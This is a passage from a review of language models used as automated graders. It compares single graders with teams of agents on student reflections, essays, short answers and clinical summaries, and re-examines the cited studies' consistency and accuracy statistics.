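An agent with a 90% chance of answering yes to an item would give the same answer in all five runs only 59% of the time. Opus 4.5 must therefore have been almost certain to give the same answer each time on nearly all of the 510 items. For items like these, dividing the work among more agents could raise unanimity by less than one percentage point, while accuracy has more room to improve.

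The quality of the rubric items probably explains much of this. The *SWE Atlas* designers dropped items that at least two of three expert reviewers considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged code changes five times against yes/no items that other models had written. It gave the same answer every time on 98 of 100 items by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 91 of 100 by Qwen3-32B. The judge was the same, so the difference presumably came from the items, although the samples are small.

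Restricting a model to yes-or-no answers does not by itself make it steady. In *Rating Roulette*, three open models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. Each model's agreement with itself across three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B.

Yes/no answers can also make a model look steadier than it is, because they hide doubt. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded prompts instead of rerunning them, and found that merging a five-point coherence scale into two categories removed 59% of the effect of rewording.

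Jev returns probabilities, which can reveal changes between runs even when the verdict stays the same. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran it five times on the same chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on cases where its average probability of a yes was close to 0.5. The probabilities changed much more often. Depending on the test, only 4% to 36% of cases got exactly the same probability in all five runs.

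### Small changes add up in the total

A model can be steady on each criterion and still give many students different totals from one run to the next. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 applicants' handwritten geometry exams four times. It judged all the criteria for a question in one call, and code added up the points. Of the 12,180 yes/no decisions, 97.07% were the same in all four runs, but only 49.0% of the applicants got the same total every time.

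Each exam had 28 criteria, so if unstable decisions were scattered at random, about 43% of exams ($0.9707^{28}$) would have none. The total score varied by at most 2 points out of 40 for 87% of applicants, and 94.7% got the same pass or fail result in every run. If a tree had three questions, each as stable as these criteria, at least 91% of reflections would get the same score in all four runs.

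One changed answer can matter more when the rule for combining answers is strict. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if every relevant node passes, so it tests repeatability separately for node ratings, pass decisions and overall grades.

The reflection tree may not reach 97% at every node. In the geometry exams, grading was unanimous at least 96% of the time on most criteria about equations, coordinates and exact values. The two least steady criteria, at 88.3% and 91.5%, were for a proof, where the model had to judge whether the student's written argument was sufficient. The reflection tree's question "Is the explanation specific and detailed?" is more like those two.

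### Graded and open-ended judgments

Models score less consistently when they have to rate degrees of quality. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 122 statements in which medical students summarized a simulated patient's case. The rubric had two yes/no components, such as factual accuracy, and four with three levels, such as how well the student narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Each model scored every statement five times with each of four prompts.

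The table shows some of the results. Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among the five runs, and exact match compares the scores with two experts' consensus scores. The step-by-step prompts told the model to think step by step, but all the prompts asked for scores only.

| Model | Prompt | Fleiss' kappa across runs | Exact match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zero-shot | 1.00 | 59% |
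| Claude Sonnet 4 | Few-shot, step by step | 0.99 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 0.59 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot, step by step | 0.94 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot, step by step | 0.92 | 67% |
| Mistral Large | Zero-shot | 0.66 | 76% |
| Mistral Large | Few-shot, step by step | 0.80 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | Zero-shot | 0.32 | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | Few-shot, step by step | 0.52 | 60% |

With the zero-shot prompt, Claude gave the same grades on every run and matched the experts 59% of the time, while Mistral Large was much less consistent but matched them 76% of the time. For GPT-4o, the model that Li and colleagues used, adding the step-by-step instruction raised kappa across runs from 0.59 to 0.94 without changing exact match. There may therefore be room for a tree built on GPT-4o to grade more consistently than a plain zero-shot prompt, but adding a short instruction to the prompt might achieve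 much the same.

Stadler and colleagues also report intraclass correlations of at least 0.88 across runs, which look more reassuring than the kappas but describe the average of five runs. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. GPT-4o's 0.92 with the zero-shot prompt corresponds to about 0.70 for a single run, and a student's work would normally be graded in only one run. The study reports repeatability only for the whole rubric, so it doesn't show whether the yes/no components were steadier than the rest.

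In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark the same work repeatedly. On structured questions, most of them worth one or two marks, 91% to 97% of items got the same mark in all five runs. No essay script got the same mark in all six runs, though the essay scale has many more possible marks, which makes exact repeats less likely. The model still ranked the essays in a similar order each time, with a correlation of about 0.85 between runs, but the correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1. The human markers often disagreed on the essays too, so their ranking was not very stable either.

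Some of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the programming homework of 23 students five times with each of four models. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, did so for 13.0%. The models also differ in other ways, so temperature is only a likely explanation for the gap. A low temperature doesn't guarantee identical scores. Yeadon and colleagues ran their main tests at zero to limit random variation, but they still measured repeatability separately.

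Turning off random sampling doesn't make a grader more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, all three models matched the human labels 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less often with sampling off than they did on average with it on.

A tree therefore has more room to improve repeatability when judgments are graded or vague, but whether it does depends on the questions that replace them. Replacing "Is the reflection detailed?" with "Does the reflection give an example?" would remove much of the doubt, though it might measure something narrower than the teacher intended.

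### Steady scores that separate little

A grader can also be steady because it gives nearly everything a similar score. In *What Platform Scores Miss*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied 167 conversations between medical students and eight AI teaching agents, which played roles such as a patient or a senior doctor. Three models scored the quality of the teaching out of 100, four times per conversation.

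| | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs (standard deviation, points) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Spread between the eight teaching agents (standard deviation, points) | 4.0 | 7.3 | 11.6 |
| Lowest and highest agent totals | 82–95 | 75–100 | 61–92 |
| Ratings at the maximum | 30% | 51% | 17% |

DeepSeek was the steadiest grader and distinguished least between the teaching agents. It was also lenient, awarding 90% of the available points on average, compared with 82% for Claude. Its extra steadiness had little practical value, because Claude's scores varied by only about a third of a point between runs, while the totals it gave the best and worst agents were 31 points apart.

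This doesn't prove that a steadier model must be worse at telling good work from bad. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen at a temperature of zero and Claude at its default setting, which may account for some of the difference in stability. A wide spread of scores is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality, and the evidence for that is limited. A medical-education expert rescored 40 of the conversations, and the expert's scores had a moderate intraclass correlation of 0.51 with Claude's totals. The researchers don't report the same check for the other two models, so DeepSeek's narrower range could in principle be more accurate.

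Scores at the top of the scale had a similar effect in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026). Seven models each graded open-ended projects three times, and the three scores were identical for 12% of submissions across all models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share, 33%, because many of its scores were at the maximum. When its scores differed, they could differ a lot, and its average difference of 4 percentage points was twice that of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

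The designer of a tree faces the same temptation to make each node more consistent by asking an easier question. If node 3 asked whether a reflection has more than 25 words, code could count them and give the same result on every run, but a student who repeated a vague sentence three times would get full marks.

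## The direct comparison on student reflections

Li and colleagues measured how often the scores matched human scores and how much that match rate varied from week to week. They conclude that the single grader is more accurate with examples, and that the agents are more accurate without examples and more stable in both cases. Only the finding about accuracy with examples has reasonable statistical support.

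### The reflections and the human scores

The reflections come from an information science course taught at Kyushu University over three terms, with different students each term. After each of 14 weekly lectures, students explained the main concepts in their own words, described what they understood and could now apply, and added any further thoughts. The dataset has 377 students and 5,278 reflections.

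That total is exactly 377 × 14, so either nobody missed a week or the count includes blank entries. Blanks seem likely over three terms, and the rubric gives them a 0. They are trivial to grade, so they would raise the match rate of every method. For example, if a tenth of the entries were blank and a grader scored all of them correctly, an overall match rate of 82.8% would mean 80.9% on the reflections students wrote.

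Human scores exist only for the first term, which had 107 students and 1,498 entries. Two research assistants and a professor scored the entries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8386. Li and colleagues do not explain how they turned the three scores into the one used for comparison. They also do not report how often two evaluators gave exactly the same score, which would show how close the best model came to human performance.

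### Match rates with and without examples

GPT-4o graded the reflections under four conditions. The figures are exact-match rates, with the reported standard deviations in brackets.

| | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader | 74.9% (3.96) | 82.8% (3.63) | 7.9 points |
| Node agents | 75.7% (2.74) | 79.5% (2.77) | 3.8 points |

Without examples, the agents matched the human score on about 12 more of the 1,498 reflections than the single grader did. With examples, they matched it on about 49 fewer.

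The study measures agreement only by exact match. It does not include a table of human scores against model scores, so we cannot tell whether the agents' errors were larger than the single grader's. They might be if an agent at the root sometimes wrongly answered "no". The study also leaves out the distribution of human scores, so we do not know how well a program that always gave the most common score would have done.

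### Testing the accuracy gaps

A different set of 1,498 reflections would have given somewhat different rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate this uncertainty by treating the test items as a random sample from a much larger supply. For two match rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ reflections, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

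Dividing the gap by its standard error gives $z$. If the graders were equally accurate, a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about one time in twenty. The two calculations are

$$z_{\text{zero-shot}} = \frac{0.757 - 0.749}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.749 \times 0.251 + 0.757 \times 0.243}{1498}}} = \frac{0.008}{0.0158} \approx 0.5,$$

$$z_{\text{few-shot}} = \frac{0.828 - 0.795}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.828 \times 0.172 + 0.795 \times 0.205}{1498}}} = \frac{0.033}{0.0143} \approx 2.3.$$

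The zero-shot gap is well within sampling error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.3-point lead for the single grader to a 3.9-point lead for the agents. The few-shot gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and its interval runs from a 0.5-point to a 6.1-point lead for the single grader.

These calculations wrongly assume that the two graders scored separate sets of reflections and that each reflection is independent of the others.

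Both graders scored the same reflections, so it is better to compare them item by item, as Miller recommends. Only the reflections that exactly one grader got right affect the result. If the single grader alone was right on $b$ reflections and the agents alone were right on $c$, then

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

With examples, $b - c$ is about 49. The single grader made about 258 errors and the agents about 307, so $b + c$ cannot exceed 565, and $z$ must be at least 2.06. If both were wrong on the same 150 reflections, $z$ would be 3.0. Pairing therefore strengthens the few-shot result. It is unlikely to make the zero-shot result significant. The gap there is 12 reflections, so $z$ would reach 1.96 only if there were fewer than 38 reflections that exactly one grader got right. Each grader made more than 360 errors, so almost all of those errors would have to be on the same reflections.

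The other assumption makes the results look more certain than they are. Each student wrote 14 reflections, and a grader that misjudges one student's terse style may do so every week. Fourteen reflections by one student then contain less information than 14 by different students. On three popular language-model tests that contain groups of related questions, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large.

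For groups of 14, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of $1 + 13\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same student. A $\rho$ of just 0.03 would bring the few-shot $z$ below 1.96 in the unpaired calculation, compared with about 0.10 in the paired example with 150 shared errors. The single grader's few-shot lead is probably real, but confirming it would require the individual scores, grouped by student.

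### Why examples helped the single grader more

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents do better than a single model without examples because the tree gives explicit guidance at each step. They think a single model can make better use of examples because it can bring them into one overall judgment. The agents may gain less from examples because coordinating and integrating information across several agents is complicated.

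The zero-shot result may not need an explanation, since chance could easily have produced a gap that small. The evidence that the single grader gained more from examples is somewhat better. The two gains differ by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 2.1 under the same simple assumptions, so $z$ is 1.9, just short of the usual significance threshold. Elaraby and Litman nevertheless cite the study as showing that several models outperform one, though they did so only in the zero-shot comparison.

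Coordination is also an odd explanation, because the node agents hardly coordinate. The content of the examples seems a more likely cause, since the single grader's examples covered all four levels while each agent's examples covered only one boundary.

Slightly lower accuracy on each question is enough to put the agents behind the single grader. With the invented mix of scores and the three-question tree used earlier, and assuming that the agents are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, a match rate of 75.7% corresponds to 90.0% accuracy on each question, and 79.5% corresponds to 91.7%. To reach the single grader's 82.8%, each agent would need to be right 93.1% of the time, which is only 1.4 percentage points more than the agents with examples, a difference that one poorly chosen example could plausibly make.

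In Elaraby and Litman's own experiments, the effect of including examples depended on how they were chosen. Giving three small models a fixed set of scored reflections lowered their QWK by 0.04 to 0.07 compared with no examples. When the prompt contained the three scored reflections most similar to the one being graded, QWK rose by 0.03 to 0.05 over the zero-shot result. Li and colleagues do not say how they chose their examples or whether they tried others. Different examples might have changed the size of the few-shot gap, and the standard errors above do not account for this.

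A little evidence from newer models suggests that node agents gain less from examples. Prescott and colleagues added two or four examples to each question for Gemma 4 12B. Four examples raised balanced accuracy on one item of their clinical scale from 33.6% to 37.9%, but the other three results were slightly lower than with no examples. They did not test a single grader, which might have gained just as little on such difficult material.

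### Testing the stability claim

Li and colleagues call the agents more stable because their standard deviations are lower, at 2.74 and 2.77, compared with 3.96 and 3.63 for the single grader. They interpret these figures as consistency across weeks, so the standard deviations presumably describe the spread of 14 weekly match rates, each based on 107 reflections.

Some spread is unavoidable with so few reflections per week. A grader that always has the same chance $p$ of matching the human score will still do better in some weeks by luck. The standard deviation expected from sampling alone is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/107}$. For the single grader without examples, that is

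$$\sqrt{\frac{0.749 \times 0.251}{107}} = 0.042,$$

or 4.2 percentage points.

| Condition | Reported standard deviation | Expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single grader, zero-shot | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| Single grader, few-shot | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Node agents, zero-shot | 2.74 | 4.15 |
| Node agents, few-shot | 2.77 | 3.90 |

The single grader's rates vary about as much as they would by chance alone, so there is no sign that its accuracy changed from week to week. The agents' rates vary less than expected, which can also happen by chance because a standard deviation calculated from only 14 values is imprecise. If the true standard deviation were 4.15, about 95% of such estimates would fall between 2.6 and 5.7, which includes the agents' 2.74.

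The formula may also overstate the expected spread, since it gives every reflection the same chance of a match. If each week had a similar mix of easy and hard reflections, the rates would vary less. But both graders scored the same reflections, so a similar mix would tend to reduce the single grader's spread as well.

The usual way to compare two spreads is to divide the larger variance by the smaller:

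$$\left(\frac{3.96}{2.74}\right)^2 \approx 2.1, \qquad \left(\frac{3.63}{2.77}\right)^2 \approx 1.7.$$

With 14 weeks for each grader, the ratio must exceed about 3.1 to be significant at the 5% level. If the two graders were equally stable, a ratio of at least 2.1 would appear about one time in five, and one of at least 1.7 about one time in three.

This test assumes that the weekly rates roughly follow a bell curve and that the two graders' rates are independent. The second assumption is doubtful because a week of unclear reflections would probably lower both rates. A test that allows for correlation between the rates could find a significant difference, but only if that correlation were about 0.8 without examples or 0.9 with them.

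The agents had the smaller spread both with and without examples. This is mildly encouraging, but both results come from the same reflections in the same weeks, so they are not independent. Scoring the other two terms by hand would have given 42 weekly rates and lowered the threshold for significance to about 1.9. If the zero-shot ratio stayed at 2.1, it would then be significant, but a few-shot ratio of 1.7 still would not be.

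Even a clear result would apply only to the match rate across weeks. Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs on the same reflections, so their study does not show which arrangement grades more consistently when rerun. The lack of reruns matters less for the accuracy comparison. Miller explains that scores vary partly because of which items are in the test and partly because the model's answers have some randomness. When a model answers each item once, the standard error covers both sources of variation.

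### Other differences between the two arrangements

The study compares two complete grading methods, which differ in more than the number of agents.

| | Single grader | Node agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide | Descriptions of the four levels | One question each from the tree |
| Examples, when given | One scored reflection for each level | Reflections with the correct yes or no for that node |
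| Calls per reflection | One | One for each question reached |
| How the score is reached | The model chooses a level | The answers lead to a level |

The single grader never saw the decision tree. If the tree's questions are clearer than the level descriptions, a single model might benefit from them just as much in one call. The agents' small zero-shot lead, if it is real, could therefore come from better wording. The single grader's lead with examples could come from more informative examples, or from judging each reflection as a whole.

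The human evaluators, whose scores the models were meant to match, used both the level descriptions and the tree. The single grader had only the descriptions, and the agents had only the tree. The results cannot show which was more useful. The single grader would have had an advantage if the evaluators scored mainly from the descriptions, and the agents would have had one if the evaluators followed the tree closely.

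### Using the scores to predict grades

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reflection scores could predict students' final grades. They trained prediction models on the first two terms and tested them on the 96 students in the third. One task was to identify at-risk students, defined as those who finished with a C, D or E. The other was to predict the exact grade from A to E.

The best accuracy in identifying at-risk students was 79.3%, from a neural network that processed each student's scores from the single grader with examples in sequence. BERT, an older language model that read the reflections themselves, reached 69.8%. Predicting that no one was at risk would have been right for 56% of the test students. For exact grades, the best accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 46.9% for BERT. That result came from the same grader's scores and a random forest, a method that combines many small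 decision trees built from data.

These results suggest that the scores contain useful information about students' progress. They do not show that a language model has to produce the scores, because Li and colleagues did not try the same predictions with human scores. BERT may also be a weak baseline, since it had only 281 students to learn from.

The predictions are also weak evidence about which grader is better. With the random forest, accuracy at identifying at-risk students was 76.6% for the single grader with examples and 76.7% for the agents with examples. One student out of 96 is about one percentage point, so this difference is meaningless. A grader's scores can also help predict grades even if it doesn't judge detail well. For example, if students who stop submitting reflections tend to get poor grades, any grader that gives blank entries a 0 will detect part of that pattern.

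### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated this comparison on a newer model. Prescott and colleagues used newer models in a similar design, but did not compare it with a single grader. A newer model might need fewer examples to learn what the evaluators meant by "highly detailed", which could shrink the single grader's lead, and it might also answer the node questions more accurately. We therefore can't tell from the 2025 results which arrangement would be better with a current model.

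In a later study of reflections, *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models*, Zhang and Luo (2025) also used GPT-4o, building a system of five agents for an AI literacy course. Only one agent scores the reflections, and it rates all four criteria from 0 to 3 in a single reply. The others check the wording for bias, add questions for the student, and write and review the feedback.

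On 84 reflections, that agent's scores had an overall QWK of 0.459 against the majority human scores and an average error of 0.467 points. Its average error was smallest on understanding of concepts (0.381), but this criterion had the lowest QWK (0.298). Neither QWK nor average error can be compared with Li and colleagues' exact-match rates.

*Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) tested the same four conditions as Li and colleagues with a newer model, GPT-5.1. The agents did better than the single model when both were given examples, the opposite of Li and colleagues' result. But the test used essays, and the agents scored content, structure and language instead of answering questions in a decision tree.

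## Comparisons on essays, short answers and clinical summaries

Essay rubrics usually cover several distinct qualities, so agents have more to divide than with the reflection rubric. Idowu and Almasoud used three GPT-5.1 specialists, for content, structure and language, and told each to ignore the qualities assigned to the others. A fourth agent, the "chairman", read their reports and gave the final score.

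All four agents run on every essay, with no decision tree to choose between them. The other designs that researchers have compared with a single grader on essays, short answers and clinical summaries don't use a decision tree either, so these studies can show whether dividing the work helps but don't test routing.

### Three specialists and a chairman

Idowu and Almasoud graded a sample of 450 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of 24,278 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had scored the collection's essays from 1 to 6. The single grader received the full rubric and returned a score with a reason. The few-shot conditions used twelve scored essays as examples, two for each level.

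| | Single grader | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| QWK, zero-shot | 0.566 | 0.592 |
| QWK, few-shot | 0.717 | 0.745 |
| Exact match, zero-shot | 49.1% | 47.6% |
| Exact match, few-shot | 54.0% | 57.1% |

With examples, the agents matched the human score on 257 essays and the single grader on 243. If the two had scored separate samples, the gap of 3.1 percentage points would have a standard error of 3.3, so chance could easily produce it. In an essay-by-essay comparison, the gap would be significant only if at least about 175 of the roughly 200 errors each method made were on the same essays. The study gives no confidence intervals for QWK.

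Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern on exact match. But of the four gaps in the two studies, only Li and colleagues' few-shot gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

Providing scored example essays raised QWK by about 0.15 for both the single grader and the agents, while using agents instead of a single grader raised it by less than 0.03. A single grader given twelve scored essays reached 0.717, compared with 0.592 for the agents without examples, and needed one call per essay instead of four.

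### Weak essays and the veto rule

The agents' advantage was concentrated among the weakest essays. This table counts exact matches at each level.

| Human score | Essays | Single, zero-shot | Agents, zero-shot | Single, few-shot | Agents, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 17 | 14 | 22 |
| 2 | 120 | 67 | 72 | 66 | 79 |
| 3 | 168 | 97 | 87 | 91 | 88 |
| 4 | 103 | 44 | 35 | 63 | 59 |
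| 5 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With examples, the agents matched the human score on 21 more of the 150 essays that deserved a 1 or a 2, a gap that is probably real ($z = 2.5$). They matched the human score on seven fewer of the 271 essays that deserved a 3 or a 4, which could be chance.

Idowu and Almasoud credit the chairman's rules for the gain on weak essays. If any specialist gives a 1, the final score must be 1, and if any gives a 2, the final score can't be higher than 3. This is plausible, but they did not run the specialists without the rules. The chairman was a language model with the rules in its prompt, and they do not report how often it followed them.

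If the agents gave lower scores overall, they would also gain matches at the bottom of the scale and lose them in the middle. The zero-shot results fit this pattern, with 11 more matches on the 1s and 2s and 19 fewer on the 3s and 4s. With examples, the gain was three times the loss, so greater strictness is a less convincing explanation for those results.

Two further checks would take little work. Researchers could average the specialists' existing scores with a few lines of code. If averaging flagged as many weak essays as the chairman did, the veto would be unnecessary. They could also lower the single grader's scores, using a rule chosen on other essays, to see whether a stricter single grader catches as many 1s.

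Idowu and Almasoud suggest using the agents to find students who need help. A teacher who did so would want to know how many better essays the agents marked down, which counts of exact matches don't show. A veto makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose an essay deserves a 2 and each of the three specialists has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 1. Any one of these errors makes the final score a 1, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong 1 is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%.

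The agents missed the human score on 41 of the 120 essays with a human score of 2, so they gave a 1 to at most 41 of them. The single grader gave a 1 to at most 54. Of the 300 essays with a human score of 3 or more, the agents missed 144 and the single grader missed 137. Some of those errors would not matter in screening, because both systems often gave a 3 or a 4 to essays with a human score of 5 or 6. But if a third of the agents' 144 errors were scores of 1 or 2, the agents would wrongly flag 48 students.

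### Extracting evidence before scoring

Wang and colleagues divided the work by stage instead of by criterion. In AutoSCORE, the first agent extracts the evidence into a form designed by hand for each task, and the second gives the score. For science answers, the first agent records any valid conclusion and counts the suggested improvements. Their single grader worked from the official rubric in one call.

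The comparison used 6,656 responses from the older ASAP collections. Three of the four tasks asked tenth-graders for short answers of under 50 words, and the fourth asked eighth-graders for essays, which averaged about 350 words. Each cell gives the single grader's result and then AutoSCORE's.

| Task | Components in the rubric | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
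| Biology | 1 | QWK | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| | | Exact match | 81.9% → 80.6% | 81.6% → 73.9% | 18.2% → 18.4% |
| Science | 3 | QWK | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| | | Exact match | 58.8% → 63.2% | 42.6% → 46.2% | 29.3% → 35.0% |
| English | 4 | QWK | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| | | Exact match | 54.8% → 60.4% | 46.3% → 53.2% | 43.0% → 49.2% |
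| Essays | 5 | QWK | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |
| | | Exact match | 28.0% → 26.9% | 34.0% → 48.8% | 12.8% → 16.5% |

QWK rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, and exact match rose in a slightly different set of nine. Averaged over the three models, the change in QWK was about zero for biology, 0.03 for science, 0.08 for English and 0.10 for the essays. The gain grew with the number of components, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument about complex rubrics. However, there were only four tasks, and the essays were also much longer than the short answers and had the lowest initial agreement, which left more room for improvement.

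The biology rubric mostly requires counting key elements. With Llama 3.1 70B, exact match on that task fell by 7.7 points, far more than expected by chance on about 1,850 answers, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.188 to 0.278. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction errors may outweigh any benefit from the extra structure, which could explain the fall. They also suggest that the task may be too simple to benefit from that structure, but this would explain only a lack of improvement.

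On science answers, the extraction agent agreed with human annotators on the conclusion 89.9% of the time, on the number of design improvements 71.7%, and on the number of improvements to validity 89.5%. If its errors were independent, the agent would get all three right for only 58% of answers. The scoring agent can recover from some of these errors because it is also given the answer, and some wrong counts don't change the score.

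The system doesn't always recover when the first agent misses something, as an example that Wang and colleagues use to introduce it may show. A student concludes that plastic B stretched most and suggests stating the kind of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first agent records only the suggestion about weight, and the second gives the answer a 2. If naming the plastic counts as an improvement, the answer deserved a 3.

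Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's exact match on the essays rose by 26.9%, but their results table shows that it fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, a relative drop of 3.9%. They probably mistook the new rate for the increase. The error is in both the preprint and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. A fall that small could be chance, and GPT-4o's QWK and mean absolute error on the essays both improved. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that AutoSCORE "consistently" improves scoring, but in the published version they changed this to "predominantly", which fits the table better.

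The AutoSCORE paper also concludes that the system is especially useful for small models, but that conclusion depends on measuring gains in percentages. For the 8B model, a rise in QWK from 0.150 to 0.261 is a 74% improvement on a very poor score. In absolute terms, its average gain over the four tasks was 0.06, about the same as GPT-4o's. Even with AutoSCORE, the 8B model had a lower QWK on every task than GPT-4o had as a single grader. A school that can afford only the small model might still use the method but should not expect good grading.

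### Five trait graders on practice essays

The largest consistent gains come from a very small test. *MAGIC* (Jordán, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Five agents each scored one trait, such as persuasiveness or grammar, and saw only that trait's rubric. An orchestrator agent then read their scores and comments and gave an overall score from 1 to 6. The single grader reasoned step by step before giving its overall score. None of the models was given scored examples.

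| Model | QWK, single grader | QWK, agents | Typical error (root mean square), single grader | Typical error, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.607 | 0.762 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.613 | 0.766 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.605 | 0.731 | 1.31 | 1.16 |

All three models improved, but they graded the same 48 essays, so this is weaker support than three separate tests. If QWK behaves roughly like a correlation coefficient, the standard error is about 0.09 for a single grader and 0.06 for the agents. The largest gap, 0.155, would then be about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of scores came from separate samples. Comparing the scores essay by essay would probably make the result look stronger.

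The essays may also be clearer cases than ordinary student work, because the exam's publisher released them with scores and commentaries to show what each level looks like. The models could have seen some of them in training, though that would help both arrangements.

When Jordán and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with an average of the five trait scores, agreement with the human scores fell. They suggest that human graders give the traits unequal weight and that the orchestrator captures this better. A weighted average might also capture it, but 48 essays are too few to choose five weights reliably and still test them. The orchestrator also had access to the essay, so it could have scored the essay as a whole and used the trait scores only as guidance.

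### Collaborative problem solving

Dividing the work among agents has not always improved accuracy. Idowu and Almasoud cite a 2025 paper by Yu Wang, Gopalakrishnan and Bergner on items for assessing collaborative problem solving. They report that its agents produced transparent rubrics but did not classify the items more accurately than a single model, though they give no figures. The items seem to have been test questions rather than students' answers, so the result has only limited bearing on grading.

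The same three researchers and Anghel presented another paper, *More Brains*, at an AIED 2025 conference workshop. Its subtitle refers to agents outperforming a single model on collaborative maths tasks, so the group's results may depend on the task.

### Agents that judge the same text and discuss it

In some systems, every agent judges the whole text and the agents then try to agree. Comparing these systems with a single model tests the value of discussion more than the value of dividing the work.

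*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models as graders of AI-written summaries of patients' medical records. The rubric has nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization, and all but one use a five-point scale. Seven physicians supplied the human scores, and the test set had 40 summaries. A single model scored all the attributes in one reply. In the best team, one agent was told to score high, another was told to score low, and an orchestrator decided the scores after receiving both agents' responses. All three were OpenAI's o3-mini.

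The main measure was an intraclass correlation with the physicians' median scores. A single o3-mini reached 0.818 with five examples and 0.803 with none, while the team, which had no examples, reached 0.768. The 95% confidence intervals overlap. Some of the single model's lead may come from repetition, since its figures use the median of seven runs, while the team ran only once because of the cost.

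One evaluation by the team of agents took 69 seconds and cost 16 cents. A single o3-mini took 16 seconds and cost 2 cents without examples, or 22 seconds and 5 cents with them. But the single model's best result used seven runs with examples, which cost about 35 cents, more than the team's result. A fair test would compare one run of each, or give both the same budget.

Whether a single GPT-4o or a team of GPT-4o agents did better depends on the measure. Without examples, the single model had an intraclass correlation of 0.730, and the two teams made up entirely of GPT-4o agents had 0.598 and 0.686. On Gwet's AC2, the teams scored higher, at 0.784 and 0.824, compared with 0.771 for the single model. For o3-mini, the single model scored higher on both measures.

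The transcripts suggest how discussion can go wrong. When the o3-mini team judged the organization of one summary, even the agent told to score low gave it a 5. The orchestrator accepted the agreement and also gave a 5. The physicians' median score was 3. Working alone, o3-mini also gave a 3 and noticed an event with the wrong timing. This is a single example, but one would expect such agreement from agents built on the same model.

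Croxford and colleagues found that the team's errors were spread fairly evenly above and below the physicians' scores, an advantage over the single model, which tended to match the physicians or score one point too high. The form of intraclass correlation they used ignores a constant difference of this kind, so leniency doesn't lower the correlation.

A team can also mix different models. *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models from 2024, including Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B. The agents first scored a text separately. If they disagreed, they read each other's scores and reasons and tried again, for up to three rounds. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then settled any remaining disagreement. The first four rows of the table cover 1,600 summaries of news articles, scored from 1 to 5. The last two cover choosing the better of two chatbot replies, with 1,000 pairs in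 each set.

| Judgment | Best single model reported | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| Coherence | 38.9% | 40.4% |
| Fluency | 46.8% | 46.9% |
| Consistency with the article | 55.9% | 48.2% |
| Chatbot replies, first set | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Chatbot replies, second set | 50.5% | 51.5% |

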